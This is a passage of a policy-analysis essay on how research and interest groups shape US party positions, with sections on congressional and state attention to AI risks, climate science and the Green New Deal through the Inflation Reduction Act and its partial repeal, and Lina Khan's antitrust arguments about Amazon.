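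On ethical questions, including bias and safety, the estimated effect of the public on Congress was 13.1 percent and not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that the public had no effect, because members wrote just 413 posts on ethics in three years. The trends over those years are more informative. Ethics grew from almost none of Congress's posts about AI to about half, but only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent of the public's. Something other than Twitter users must have caused most of the rise in Congress, and experts and news coverage are plausible causes. In an earlier dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), Schiff concluded that experts were still the main influence on the AI agenda.

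The "public" in this study consists of people who used an AI hashtag before ChatGPT existed, and many of them probably worked in technology. Members and the public could also have been reacting to the same news in the same week. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) describes a multi-state study which found that state legislators responded to both constituents and national politicians, and that politically engaged partisans influenced them more than other residents did. A politician who seems to follow the public on AI may therefore be following activists.

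### Experiments that measured decisions

Adam Zelizer tested whether information changes what legislators do, which earlier theories had mostly assumed. Zelizer worked for a caucus in an unnamed Southern state legislature and met about 75 legislators, as described in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each legislator four, chosen at random, so that legislators who heard about a bill could be compared fairly with those who did not. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) found that the briefings increased cosponsorship. Legislators also took cues from their best-informed colleagues, so briefing one member could affect several.

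Cosponsoring a bill is much closer to influence than a click is, but it is still a weak commitment. Someone who worked for a caucus inside the legislature also gave the briefings in person, and the bills concerned veterans, a subject the parties seldom fight over. A think tank emailing a summary of a paper on AI risk would have neither advantage.

The strongest evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments involving 2,150 municipalities. In one, mayors and other local officials were willing to pay for the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs after hearing them. They gave more weight to studies with larger samples. In another, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities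 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

The Brazilian result shows that a lack of information sometimes holds up a policy, but it would be a mistake to expect an effect of the same size where the main obstacle is opposition. Reminder letters are cheap and well supported by evidence, a mayor can order them without asking a legislature, and nobody loses income when they are sent. A bill requiring tests of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, would cost well-funded companies money, and no member of Congress can adopt it alone.

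None of these experiments tracked a party's position over time. A direct test would give research on AI to some parties at random, keep it from others, and compare their positions several years later. This can't be done nationally because there is only one national Democratic Party. There are many state parties, but they share donors, advocacy groups and national leaders, so a finding given to one would soon reach the rest.

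### Help for legislators who already agree

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue that an outside group can change what Congress does without changing anyone's mind. Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if lobbying means persuading people or buying votes. Hall and Deardorff explain this by arguing that legislators support far more causes than they have time to work on. Lobbyists give members who already lean their way a "legislative subsidy" of free information, drafting or staff time.

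In economic terms, a subsidy relaxes the legislator's budget without changing the legislator's preferences. Suppose an office has 40 spare hours a month and supports two bills, one on hiring algorithms and one on rural clinics. Each needs 40 hours of work, so the office can advance only one. If a civil rights group provides a draft and a research memo that save 30 hours on the hiring bill, the office can finish that bill in 10 hours and has 30 left for the clinics bill. An office that opposed the hiring bill would have no use for even a good draft, so the group has little reason to offer it one.

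A group trying to persuade legislators would focus on undecided members, and its success would show up as changed votes. A group that subsidises legislators' work focuses on its allies, and if it succeeds, they produce more bills, amendments and hearings but vote as they would have anyway. Zelizer's briefings could have worked either way, since a legislator might cosponsor a bill because the briefing was convincing or because it saved them from having to read the bill.

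The subsidy theory fits much of the citation evidence well. A committee that cites think tanks on its own side may simply be using the most readily available help, and Furnas and colleagues call what ideological think tanks give partisan policymakers "legislative subsidies". The theory fits less well when an issue is so new that members have no settled view, because somebody has to persuade the first few members that a risk is real before there are any allies to subsidise. On AI, therefore, persuasion probably matters most early on, and drafting and staff time matter more once a bloc of sympathetic members exists.

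The theory also assumes that legislators know roughly what they and their voters want. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, asked senior congressional aides to estimate public opinion in their own district or state on five issues, including carbon emissions and background checks for gun buyers. The aides' answers were systematically wrong compared with estimates from large public surveys. Aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information had more skewed estimates, and aides also tended to assume that constituents shared their own opinions.

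The link with business groups is partly a correlation, since aides with skewed views may choose such groups. The sample was small, and none of the issues was AI. Still, the study complicates the theory that politicians follow voters, because they follow what their offices believe about voters. Groups that send free research may also shape that belief.

### Which risks reached the state AI committees

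A direct comparison of research with what policymakers wrote down is available for the states. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these had published reports. They compared the risks in those reports with the AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 700 risks from 65 documents into categories. The categories closest to the five families of AI risk claims gave these results:

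| Family of claims | Closest category | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| Job loss | Greater inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Data centres | Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| Misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of control | AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

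The state reports mentioned discrimination and jobs about as often as the research documents did, but none mentioned loss of control. Half of the state reports also mentioned that systems work less well for some groups, compared with 17 percent of the research documents.

The comparison favours the research documents, which were included in the repository because they catalogue AI risks, while the state reports ran from 5 to 100 pages and also covered benefits. The researchers counted any mention, however brief. Eleven of the 18 reports gave economic growth as a reason for the committee's work and ten gave better government services, so a committee might have left out loss of control because nobody had asked about it. The reports date from 2020 to 2025 and provide little evidence of what Democrats in Congress thought, then or later.

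The reports preserved the subject of a claim better than its conditions and context. Migineishvili and colleagues found that the reports tended to treat risks in isolation, as faults in a particular system. For biased algorithms, they often proposed a risk assessment without addressing what to do if the bias comes from decades of unequal policing or lending and no better data exist. They used words such as "high-risk" and "misuse" without defining them. Georgia's report urged the legislature to keep monitoring and updating state law, but did not specify which laws or how. A company and a civil rights group could support such a recommendation equally easily, and whoever writes the bill will have to supply the missing definitions.

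New Jersey's committee said that the state should put underserved communities first, but 19 of the 35 outside participants who informed its report came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups.

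## Climate science, the Green New Deal and the Inflation Reduction Act

Climate policy has a long enough record to trace one claim from a scientific report into law and through that law's partial repeal. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, published a special report on 1.5°C of global warming. In February 2019 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey cited it at the top of a resolution calling for a Green New Deal. In August 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which paid for parts of what the resolution proposed. Republicans repealed much of the act in July 2025.

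### Three versions of the 2030 claim

The best-known number in the IPCC report is a cut of about 45 percent in global net carbon dioxide emissions from 2010 levels by 2030. *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC*, the report's summary for policymakers (Allen, Babiker and colleagues, 2018), gives this figure for "model pathways with no or limited overshoot of 1.5°C", in which net emissions reach zero around 2050. A pathway is a computer scenario of how the world's economy and energy use might develop, and overshoot means passing 1.5°C for a while before temperatures fall again. In the middle half of these pathways, the cut by 2030 is between 40 and 60 percent.

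The U.S. House of Representatives' Green New Deal resolution, *H. Res. 109* (2019), repeats most of the IPCC report's numbers but words the statement differently. Its preamble cites the report and a US government climate assessment for the findings that warming must stay below 1.5°C to avoid the most severe impacts and that this "will require" the emissions cuts.

| | IPCC summary | Green New Deal resolution | "12 years" slogan |
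|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the 2030 figure | Result of models that meet a chosen limit | Requirement | Deadline |
| Cut by 2030 | About 45% (middle half: 40–60%) | 40 to 60% | None given |
| Gases | Carbon dioxide | Greenhouse gases | None given |
| Whose emissions | The world's | The world's, with the US in "a leading role" | None given |
| When warming reaches 1.5°C | Probably 2030–2052 at the current rate | No date | Often taken to be 2030 |

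The Green New Deal resolution kept the IPCC's baseline year, target years and global scope. It dropped the central estimate and made the range across models the requirement. It also applied that requirement to greenhouse gases rather than carbon dioxide alone, which makes the target stricter. Methane falls by 35 percent or more by 2050 in the IPCC's pathways, so much of it remains when carbon dioxide reaches net zero.

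Some of the resolution's omissions matter more than the wording. The IPCC summary also gave figures for staying below 2°C, with emissions falling about 25 percent by 2030 and reaching net zero around 2070. The resolution omits this easier target. Its preamble warns that 2°C of warming would destroy more than 99 percent of coral reefs, which matches the summary, but leaves out the summary's projection that reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90 percent even at 1.5°C. Most of the IPCC's pathways use more nuclear power and more carbon capture at fossil-fuel plants, and all of them remove carbon dioxide from the air. The resolution mentions neither nuclear power nor carbon capture by name, and limits carbon removal to "proven low-tech solutions" such as planting forests. Some pathways don't use the most contested removal technology, so this choice was compatible with the science, but the IPCC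 had not recommended it.

Most of the resolution's programme did not come from the IPCC report. The resolution called for a ten-year national mobilisation, a guaranteed job with a family-sustaining wage, high-quality health care, affordable housing, stronger unions and freedom from monopolies. The IPCC report discusses poverty but does not present any of these measures as a plan for the United States. The ten-year mobilisation was also meant to achieve net-zero greenhouse gas emissions, which, read literally, gave the United States a date about twenty years earlier than the global one in the preamble.

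The 12-year slogan came from the press. A Guardian headline, *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN* (Watts, 2018), spread it on the day the IPCC report was released, and other newspapers ran similar versions. Carbon Brief quoted one that gave the world "barely 10 years". *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the number to the IPCC's estimate of when warming would reach 1.5°C. The likely range was 2030 to 2052, or 12 to 34 years after 2018, and the slogan reflects only the lower end. The 12 years can also be read as the time left to make the 2030 emissions cuts.

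In January 2019 Ocasio-Cortez said that the world would end in 12 years if people did not address climate change. The NASA scientist Kate Marvel told Axios that "climate change isn't a cliff we fall off" (*Climate scientists refute 12-year deadline to curb global warming*, 2019). ThinkProgress, a news site run by a Democratic-aligned think tank, defended the remark, arguing that avoiding catastrophe did require sharp emissions cuts by 2030. In *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (2019), Myles Allen, the IPCC lead author responsible for the warming estimate, put the best estimate for reaching 1.5°C at around 2040 and pointed out that the IPCC had not identified 1.5°C as a threshold beyond which disaster follows. He also rejected the idea that people could wait 12 years to act, because the pathways with a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of staying below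 1.5°C start cutting emissions immediately.

Both sides were partly right, because climate change was urgent but the slogan wrongly implied a sudden collapse at the deadline. Asayama and colleagues feared that people would stop trusting climate science when 2030 passed without a visible collapse, and that the deadline would appeal only to those already worried. They acknowledged, however, that it may have helped the youth climate movement. The slogan spread through headlines and interviews, but it does not appear in the resolution that members signed, which stayed much closer to the research.

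### Who carried the Green New Deal

Ocasio-Cortez had campaigned on a Green New Deal in the spring of 2018, and Data for Progress, a left-wing polling and policy group, published a detailed plan under that name in September, a month before the IPCC report. The report therefore gave people who already had a programme figures to cite and a stronger case for acting quickly, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

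The Sunrise Movement, an organisation of young climate activists, put pressure on Democratic leaders. A week after the 2018 midterms, its members occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, the incoming Speaker, and Ocasio-Cortez joined them. New Consensus, a small think tank, worked on the policy behind the resolution. Former staff of Governor Jay Inslee's presidential campaign founded Evergreen Action in 2020 to keep promoting his climate plans. Sunrise and Evergreen each paired a charity with a 501(c)(4), and foundation grants and individual donations paid for much of the work.

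Unions disagreed about the Green New Deal. The Service Employees International Union, many of whose members work in health care and public services, endorsed it in 2019. The energy committee of the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, objected that the resolution threatened its members' jobs and made promises that nobody could keep. The sponsors had tried to prevent this objection by including commitments to "high-quality union jobs that pay prevailing wages" and to wage parity for workers hurt by the transition. But miners and power-plant workers had little reason to give up their current jobs for ones that the resolution only promised.

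Judged by cosponsorship and votes, the Green New Deal resolution was never the party's position. LegiScan's *US HR109* (2019) lists 102 sponsors, all Democrats, a large minority of the party's 235-member caucus. LegiScan's *US HR332* (2021) lists 105 for the 2021 version, so two years of campaigning hardly changed the number. Support was stronger among presidential candidates. The cosponsors of the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 59* (2019) included Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren, Kamala Harris, Cory Booker, Kirsten Gillibrand and Amy Klobuchar, who all sought the 2020 nomination. But cosponsoring committed them to very little. When the Republican leader called a vote on the resolution in March 2019, hoping to embarrass Democrats, nearly all of them voted "present".

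### Why cap-and-trade failed in 2009 and 2010

The activists of 2018 were reacting to the earlier defeat of a cap-and-trade bill. Under cap-and-trade, the government limits total emissions, issues permits up to that limit and lets companies trade them. It lowers the limit over time, so permits become scarcer and pollution more expensive. Economists had developed the idea, and some Republicans had supported it. In 2007 several large companies and environmental organisations formed the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to get Congress to pass such a law. The House passed a bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. In July 2010 the Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up without holding a vote, because no version could get the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster.

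Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, blames much of this on USCAP's strategy. Its members spent years negotiating over permits, believing that a bargain between environmentalists and executives would pass with modest changes. The companies were expected to deliver crucial Republican votes, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013). Skocpol argues that this strategy might work in a parliamentary system, where a government can push an agreed bill through, but that members of Congress answer to their own states and districts. USCAP had little organisation there. In the summer of 2009, protesters from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, filled Democrats' public meetings. Supporters of health reform could call on a national network of unions and consumer groups, but the climate campaign staged only a few events.

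Republican senators also had good reason to fear primary challenges. Mike Castle of Delaware, who had voted for cap-and-trade in the House, lost the 2010 Senate primary to a Tea Party candidate. John McCain, who had cosponsored earlier climate bills, faced a primary challenge from the right and stopped supporting climate legislation.

Eric Pooley, a journalist who had written a history of the campaign and then joined the Environmental Defense Fund, a USCAP member, replied in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* that USCAP was only one part of a plan that also included unions, veterans and faith groups. He argued that the 2008 election had opened a brief opportunity, with no time to build a movement first. He blamed the campaign's execution, not its strategy, and said President Obama's decision to put health care first made matters worse. The climate blogger Joe Romm, also replying on Grist,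 assigned 60 percent of the blame to fossil-fuel companies and their political and media allies, and 30 percent to the mainstream press. Time argued that no strategy would have won 60 votes. It contrasted health reform, which addressed people's economic insecurity, with cap-and-trade, which would have raised their energy bills.

Skocpol replied to the critics in Grist's *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate* that the bill had never been close, because more than two dozen Democratic senators had voted in April 2009 to rule out passing climate legislation by simple majority. This is a good answer to those who thought Obama could have forced the bill through. It also supports Time's argument, because a year of better organising would have had to win over many reluctant Democrats as well as some Republicans. The comparison with health reform shows that USCAP was badly prepared for the opposition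 it met, but not that a better-prepared campaign would have won.

The Scholars Strategy Network's *The Politics of America's Fight against Global Warming* notes that the Rockefeller Family Fund, a foundation that supports environmental causes, commissioned Skocpol's study, which bore on how such donors should spend their money. Parts of the movement took up the study's call for mass organising. In Slow Boring's *What is the climate left doing?*, Matthew Yglesias complained that climate groups had learned the wrong lesson. In 2021 they were attacking a bipartisan infrastructure bill from the left, which Yglesias called "Potemkin Skocpolism" because it had the look of a mass movement without the pressure on moderates that a real one could apply. Dave Karpf, who studies political advocacy, accepted that passing laws is hard but sided with the activists.

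### How the parties moved apart

In 1970 the average Democrat and the average Republican in Congress were 24 points apart on the scorecard of the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that rates members by their votes. According to Skocpol, the gap was 13.5 points in 1980, 29 in 1990, 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. Republican legislators shifted well before their own voters did.

Organised doubt about climate science grew in the same years. Jacques, Dunlap and Freeman, whose work Skocpol uses, found 141 books published between 1972 and 2005 that disputed environmental problems. Conservative think tanks had sponsored 130 of them or had ties to their authors. Companies and wealthy foundations funded the think tanks, and the sociologist Robert Brulle suspected that ideological donors mattered even more than businesses. The money is hard to trace because much of it passed through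 anonymous channels. Brulle estimated that opponents had spent less in total than environmentalists, but had spent it on politics and public opinion while environmentalists paid for technical solutions.

Republican politicians already had allies in the oil and coal industries, and the books gave them a respectable reason to keep doing what those allies wanted. Skocpol does not claim that the books changed Republican votes. Americans for Prosperity, a group funded by the oil and chemicals billionaires Charles and David Koch, could also threaten Republicans who compromised. Fred Upton, a Michigan Republican with a moderate record on the environment, disowned his earlier statements on climate change while seeking to chair the House energy committee, and joined the group in suing to stop federal limits on greenhouse gases.

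Public concern about global warming rose and fell with what politicians said and did. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about it rose from 26 percent in 2004 to 41 percent in March 2007, after Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, and then fell. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins combined many polls into a quarterly index of concern for the 2000s and tested what moved it. Politicians' statements and votes had the largest effect, while extreme weather and news of scientific findings had no significant effect. This correlation cannot fully show whether politicians led public opinion or followed it, but it suggests that most people learned what to think about climate research from their party, so a stronger scientific report could do little to reunite the public.

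Environmental organisations already belonged to the Democratic coalition, so the party's move resembles what Karol calls coalition maintenance. Their membership did not determine which climate policy the party would choose.

### Why subsidies won over a carbon price

Three weeks before the Green New Deal resolution, the Wall Street Journal published the Climate Leadership Council's *Economists' Statement on Carbon Dividends* (2019), which called for a rising carbon tax with all the revenue returned to citizens in equal payments. The group lists 28 Nobel laureates, four former chairs of the Federal Reserve and 15 former chairs of the president's Council of Economic Advisers among the original signatories. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, notes that 2,500 economists had already supported carbon taxes or auctioned permits in a 1997 statement. Kaufman (2019), in *Leading Economists Offer 5 Carbon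 Tax Recommendations*, judged that basic economics supported three and a half of the 2019 statement's five points.

A carbon tax makes every polluting choice more expensive, so people and companies find the cheapest ways to cut emissions, including ways that no official has thought of. If the tax is $50 a tonne and the average household causes 20 tonnes a year, households pay $1,000 on average, and each gets a $1,000 cheque. A family that causes 14 tonnes pays $700 and gains $300, while one that causes 30 tonnes pays $1,500 and loses $500. Richer households usually cause more emissions, so most families receive more than they pay.

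The tax's political drawback is that people see it whenever they buy fuel, while the rebate cheque comes separately and may attract little notice. Skocpol favoured rebates for that reason, hoping to make them impossible to miss, but observed that reporters had covered the taxes in an early 2013 Senate bill and ignored its rebates. Washington State's mostly Democratic voters rejected carbon charges in 2016 and 2018. The Wilson Center's *Carbon Pricing Enters Middle Age* attributes the generally low carbon prices and many exemptions elsewhere to these visible costs and the fossil-fuel industry's opposition.

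The left also distrusted the tax's supporters. Markey objected that ExxonMobil endorsed a carbon tax only at a price too low to reduce oil use much, and that large energy companies wanted immunity from lawsuits and the repeal of regulations in return (Hewett 2020). Sunrise thought it unjust to charge the public when Congress could tax the wealthy. Jacobin's *It's Time to Abandon Carbon Pricing* (2019) granted that pricing was a good idea in theory but called for policies with immediate gains for workers. The political scientists Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes argued in 2020 that carbon prices are hard to enact, too low to work and too unpopular to last, according to *The Immediate Case for a Carbon Price* (Majkut 2020), which disagreed with their conclusion. State of the Planet (2021), a Columbia University publication, still considered a carbon tax part of the ideal policy but said subsidies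 were politically easier.

Subsidies had organised supporters within the party. Construction unions, manufacturers and solar installers could expect work from them, while few of the households that would gain from a carbon dividend knew about it. Economists who favoured a carbon tax could not threaten politicians with a primary challenge. This fits the theory that groups, more than expert agreement, decide what a party adopts. Senate rules do not explain the choice, because they allowed Democrats to pass a carbon tax through the same simple-majority budget procedure they used for subsidies. Some Senate Democrats proposed one in 2021, but they needed every Democratic vote, and Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state, opposed it.

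### From the 2020 primary to the Inflation Reduction Act

Inslee ran for president almost entirely on climate and dropped out early, but other candidates borrowed from his detailed plans. Sunrise endorsed Sanders and gave Joe Biden's climate plan a failing grade. After Biden won the primary, his campaign and Sanders's set up joint task forces to reconcile their supporters. Ocasio-Cortez and John Kerry led the one on climate, and Varshini Prakash, a founder of Sunrise, was a member. It recommended carbon-free electricity by 2035, as Inslee had proposed, and Biden and the party platform both adopted that date. The party took up some of the Green New Deal's contents but not its name. Biden's campaign website called it a "crucial framework", but Biden said in the first presidential debate that he did not support it.

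In office, Biden pledged to cut US emissions by 50 to 52 percent from 2005 levels by 2030. Congress never put that target into law. Manchin blocked a programme that would have paid utilities to add clean power and fined those that fell behind, and then rejected the larger bill that contained it. In July 2022, Manchin and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, privately agreed on a smaller bill. Congress passed it in August with no Republican votes.

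| Green New Deal resolution | Inflation Reduction Act |
|---|---|
| Net-zero emissions through a ten-year mobilisation | No emissions target; many subsidies lasting about ten years |
| All electricity from clean sources | Tax credits for clean power, with no requirement to build it |
| Upgrades to all buildings | Tax credits and rebates for insulation and heat pumps |
| Electric vehicles, public transport, high-speed rail | Tax credits for electric vehicles and chargers; no high-speed rail programme |
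| Clean manufacturing at home | Tax credits for making solar panels, batteries and other parts |
| Union jobs at prevailing wages | Larger credits for projects that pay prevailing wages and train apprentices |
| Investment in "frontline and vulnerable communities" | Environmental justice grants and bonus credits for some poorer areas |
| Jobs, housing and health care for all | No job or housing guarantee; cheaper health insurance and some drugs |

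The wage rules show what the unions gained, but they are not proof that anyone copied the resolution, because "prevailing wages" is an old phrase in US labour law. Subsidies for wind power already dated from 1992. The Green New Deal campaign's main contributions were to make climate spending a test of whether a Democratic president had stayed loyal to the left, and to attach labour and justice provisions to that spending. On technology, the Act was closer to the IPCC report than the resolution had been, since it funded nuclear power and carbon capture. It also tied new wind and solar leases on federal land and water to continued oil and gas leasing, which Sunrise had never wanted.

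The Act is also consistent with both sides of the dispute over 2009. It offered the direct benefits that Skocpol had called for, and pressure from activists had made climate a priority. But two senators settled the final text in private, as Pooley would have expected. The Act was named for inflation rather than climate, and in *Climate Bidenomics*, Battistoni and Mann found climate change "surprisingly absent" from a later debate on the left about Biden's economic policy, whose centrepiece was the Act.

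### Repeal, and whether to mention climate

Supporters hoped that the people who benefited from the subsidies would defend them against repeal. Much of the new factory investment went to Republican districts, and in 2024 eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders to keep at least some of the credits. But most of those still in office voted for the budget law that President Trump signed in July 2025. It ended the credits for electric vehicles within months and those for home improvements at the end of the year, and it set early deadlines for new wind and solar projects to start construction or begin operating. Credits for nuclear power, grid batteries and carbon capture mostly survived, with new conditions. Three years was too short for factory owners and workers to become a group that Republicans feared more than they feared Trump. A carbon tax might not have lasted any longer, since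 Australia repealed its own in 2014 after two years.

Democrats then argued about whether to mention climate at all, and the argument continued into 2026. The Searchlight Institute, a think tank that Adam Jentleson founded after criticising "the groups", advised candidates in 2025 to talk about energy costs and avoid the phrase "climate change". Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island wanted the party to say more about climate, especially about the fossil-fuel industry's political spending and the effect of climate change on home insurance. The Democrats who won the 2025 races for governor in New Jersey and Virginia campaigned on electricity bills, which data centres had helped to make a local issue.

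According to Skocpol, consultants had given similar advice after the defeats of 2010, urging environmentalists to talk even more about green jobs, public health and foreign oil instead of warming. But in the index that Brulle and colleagues built, public concern rose when Democratic politicians spoke about the threat, so talking about it less may lower concern. Those data end in 2010, and a more worried public does not necessarily vote on climate. A candidate with one election to win can reasonably follow Searchlight's advice, but if every Democrat does, fewer voters may care about the problem when the party next has the votes to act on it.

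## Antitrust scholarship and Democratic policy on large technology firms

As a law student, Lina Khan argued in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017) that US antitrust law could not deal with Amazon because courts and regulators judged companies mainly by the prices consumers paid. Four years later she chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. By then leading Democrats had turned against large technology firms and adopted much of her argument. But several of its main ideas had reached them before the article appeared, just as the Green New Deal predated the climate report its sponsors cited.

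### The consumer-welfare standard

Until the 1970s, courts and regulators focused mainly on market structure. They assumed that a few large firms would compete less than many small ones, and blocked mergers on that ground. Mullins (2019), in *Big Tech Is About to Spend a Ton of Money to Fight*, recalls that the government stopped two Los Angeles grocery chains from merging because together they would have had 7.5 percent of the local market.

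Robert Bork argued in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) that antitrust law's only legitimate goal was "consumer welfare". On this view, a merger that makes firms more efficient is good, even if fewer firms remain. The Supreme Court adopted the phrase in 1979, and the Reagan administration rewrote the government's merger guidelines along similar lines in 1982. Bork, unusually, counted a monopoly's owners as consumers too, so a price rise that only moved money from shoppers to shareholders did no harm by his measure. Courts and agencies mostly ignored this and looked at whether prices rose or output fell.

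Khan thought this standard missed two dangers. One was predatory pricing, which means selling at a loss to drive out rivals. Suppose a retailer buys a million boxes of nappies at $10 each and sells them at $8, losing $2 million. Under a 1993 Supreme Court ruling, a rival that sues must show that the price was below cost and that the retailer was likely to recoup the $2 million later by overcharging. Economists of the Chicago School, to which Bork belonged, thought no sensible firm would try predatory pricing, because new sellers would appear as soon as it raised its price, making it very unlikely to recoup its losses.

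Khan argued that Amazon's investors did not require it to recoup its losses quickly. The company lost money in each of its first seven years, and in 2015 its shares traded at more than 900 times its earnings. It could also recover a loss on nappies years later, on other products or through fees on the merchants who use its site, and a court would have trouble tracing the recovery. Khan's best-known example was Quidsi, the owner of Diapers.com. After Quidsi refused to sell to Amazon, Amazon cut its nappy prices by up to 30 percent, and Quidsi agreed to a sale in 2010. *The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, counters that competition in online nappy sales then emerged anyway and that consumers gained from Amazon's pricing.

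The other danger was that Amazon both ran a marketplace and sold goods in it. Merchants who depended on the site to reach customers were giving a competitor data on what sold well. Prices might stay low throughout, so a test based on prices could miss the problem.

Khan offered two remedies without choosing between them. Congress and the courts could restore the older rules, which would make predatory pricing easier to prove and limit dominant platforms' expansion into new businesses. Alternatively, they could accept that such platforms were monopolies and regulate them like railways, with a duty to serve all customers on fair terms. Khan also conceded that the existing standard allowed some consideration of other harms. Over the previous decade, the FTC had alleged harm to innovation in roughly a third of its merger cases.

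### What Democrats had adopted before the article

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | The journalist Barry Lynn starts an anti-monopoly programme, later called Open Markets, at the think tank New America |
| 2011–14 | Khan works there as a policy analyst |
| Early 2016 | An adviser to Senator Elizabeth Warren contacts Khan; Warren has dinner with Khan and Lynn |
| April 2016 | President Obama orders agencies to find ways to increase competition |
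| June 2016 | Warren gives a speech on monopoly at an Open Markets event |
| July 2016 | Democrats put antitrust back in their platform |
| January 2017 | Khan's article appears |
| July 2017 | Democratic leaders in Congress publish "A Better Deal" |

Lynn had little success at first. Prominent legislators refused to take his calls, and he supplemented his income by writing for an airline magazine, Mullins reports. His team published journalism about people hurt by monopolies, mostly in the *Washington Monthly*, where Khan wrote about airlines and chicken farming. The columnist Paul Krugman cited their work in 2012. In her article, Khan thanks Lynn for introducing her to the subject.

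In the speech *Reigniting Competition in the American Economy* (Warren, 2016), Warren had already said that Google, Apple and Amazon ran platforms that small companies depended on while competing with those same companies. Three of the speech's footnotes cite a short piece Khan wrote for Politico that April, and another cites Lynn's book. The New Yorker's *How Elizabeth Warren Came Up with a Plan to Break Up Big Tech* reports that Khan and Lynn had suggested breaking up some dominant companies over dinner with Warren.

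The article therefore cannot have started the change. Khan may have been working on it when she met Warren, so the senator could have heard some of its contents early, but in conversation rather than through a law journal. Open Markets gave Warren's office free help of the kind Hall and Deardorff call a legislative subsidy. Warren had studied bankruptcy and the finances of middle-class families, and already distrusted large banks.

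"A Better Deal", the agenda released six months after the article, also owed little to the article's distinctive arguments. Skadden (2017), a law firm's commentary, describes three antitrust proposals. First, regulators would have to consider wages, jobs, quality and innovation as well as price when reviewing mergers, and the largest mergers would be illegal unless the companies could prove their benefits. Second, regulators would check later whether merged companies had kept their promises. Third, a new official, the "Trust Buster", would recommend investigations. The idea of making companies prove that a merger is harmless had appeared in a paper that the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the party's leaders, released on the day of Warren's speech.

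The agenda singled out airlines, telecoms, beer, food and eyeglasses, according to Fox Business' *Democrats' 'Better Deal' economic blueprint takes aim at big companies*. A column in The Fiscal Times credited Lynn's team with the thinking behind the agenda but said it barely mentioned Google, Facebook and Amazon. The clearest reference to them was a line about companies using consumer data to stifle competition. Two months later, Senator Amy Klobuchar turned the merger proposals into two bills.

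At this stage, the article mainly gave Amazon's critics authority. "Nobody would pay attention to us before," Lynn's colleague Phil Longman told Mullins, "because we didn't have a PhD after our names." Khan had no PhD either, but lawyers and editors took the *Yale Law Journal* more seriously than the *Washington Monthly*. By March 2017, *The Economist* was citing the article in a briefing on Amazon. The article also gave critics a legal explanation of how a company that kept its prices low could be a dangerous monopoly.

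### Economists' objections and the evidence on market power

Defenders of the consumer-welfare standard criticized the Democrats' "Better Deal" antitrust agenda. Abbott (2017), in *Democratic Party “Better Deal” Antitrust Proposals Would be a “Worse Deal”*, called it a return to the discredited idea that bigness is bad. Skadden's lawyers complained that the agenda did not explain how to reconcile consumers' interests with its other aims. Suppose a merger of two supermarket chains would save shoppers $50 million a year but close stores that employ 300 people. A judge who looks only at prices could approve it, but one who must also protect jobs would have to decide how many dollars a job is worth. Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading antitrust scholar, objected that antitrust law was not designed to solve political problems such as corporate influence over Congress.

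Khan answered that judges should examine the competitive process instead of adding more outcomes to the list. They would ask whether a firm had a conflict of interest or could shut out rivals, which might be easier than forecasting prices. This is a fair defense of Khan's own position but not of "A Better Deal", which did add outcomes.

Some economists took a middle position. Carl Shapiro, a former member of Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, wanted stricter merger control but saw no need to abandon the consumer-welfare standard. He also criticised evidence that Democrats had relied on, the council's April 2016 report that the 50 largest firms' share of revenue was rising in most sectors. He pointed out that a sector such as "retail trade" is far too broad to show whether shoppers in any town have fewer stores to choose from.

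Warren's speech relied on the economist John Kwoka's study of past mergers, which found that prices usually rose sharply even when regulators had attached conditions to a merger. Two FTC economists, Michael Vita and David Osinski, later argued that Kwoka had studied too few mergers, from too few industries, to support general conclusions.

In the best-known estimate of market power, Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger calculated that the average US markup, the percentage by which a product's price exceeds the cost of making one more unit, rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. James Traina found that most of the increase disappears if marketing and management count as costs. Markups can also rise when competition is working as it should, because efficient firms win customers from inefficient ones. The first version of the estimate circulated in August 2017, a month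 after "A Better Deal", so it cannot have prompted the agenda.

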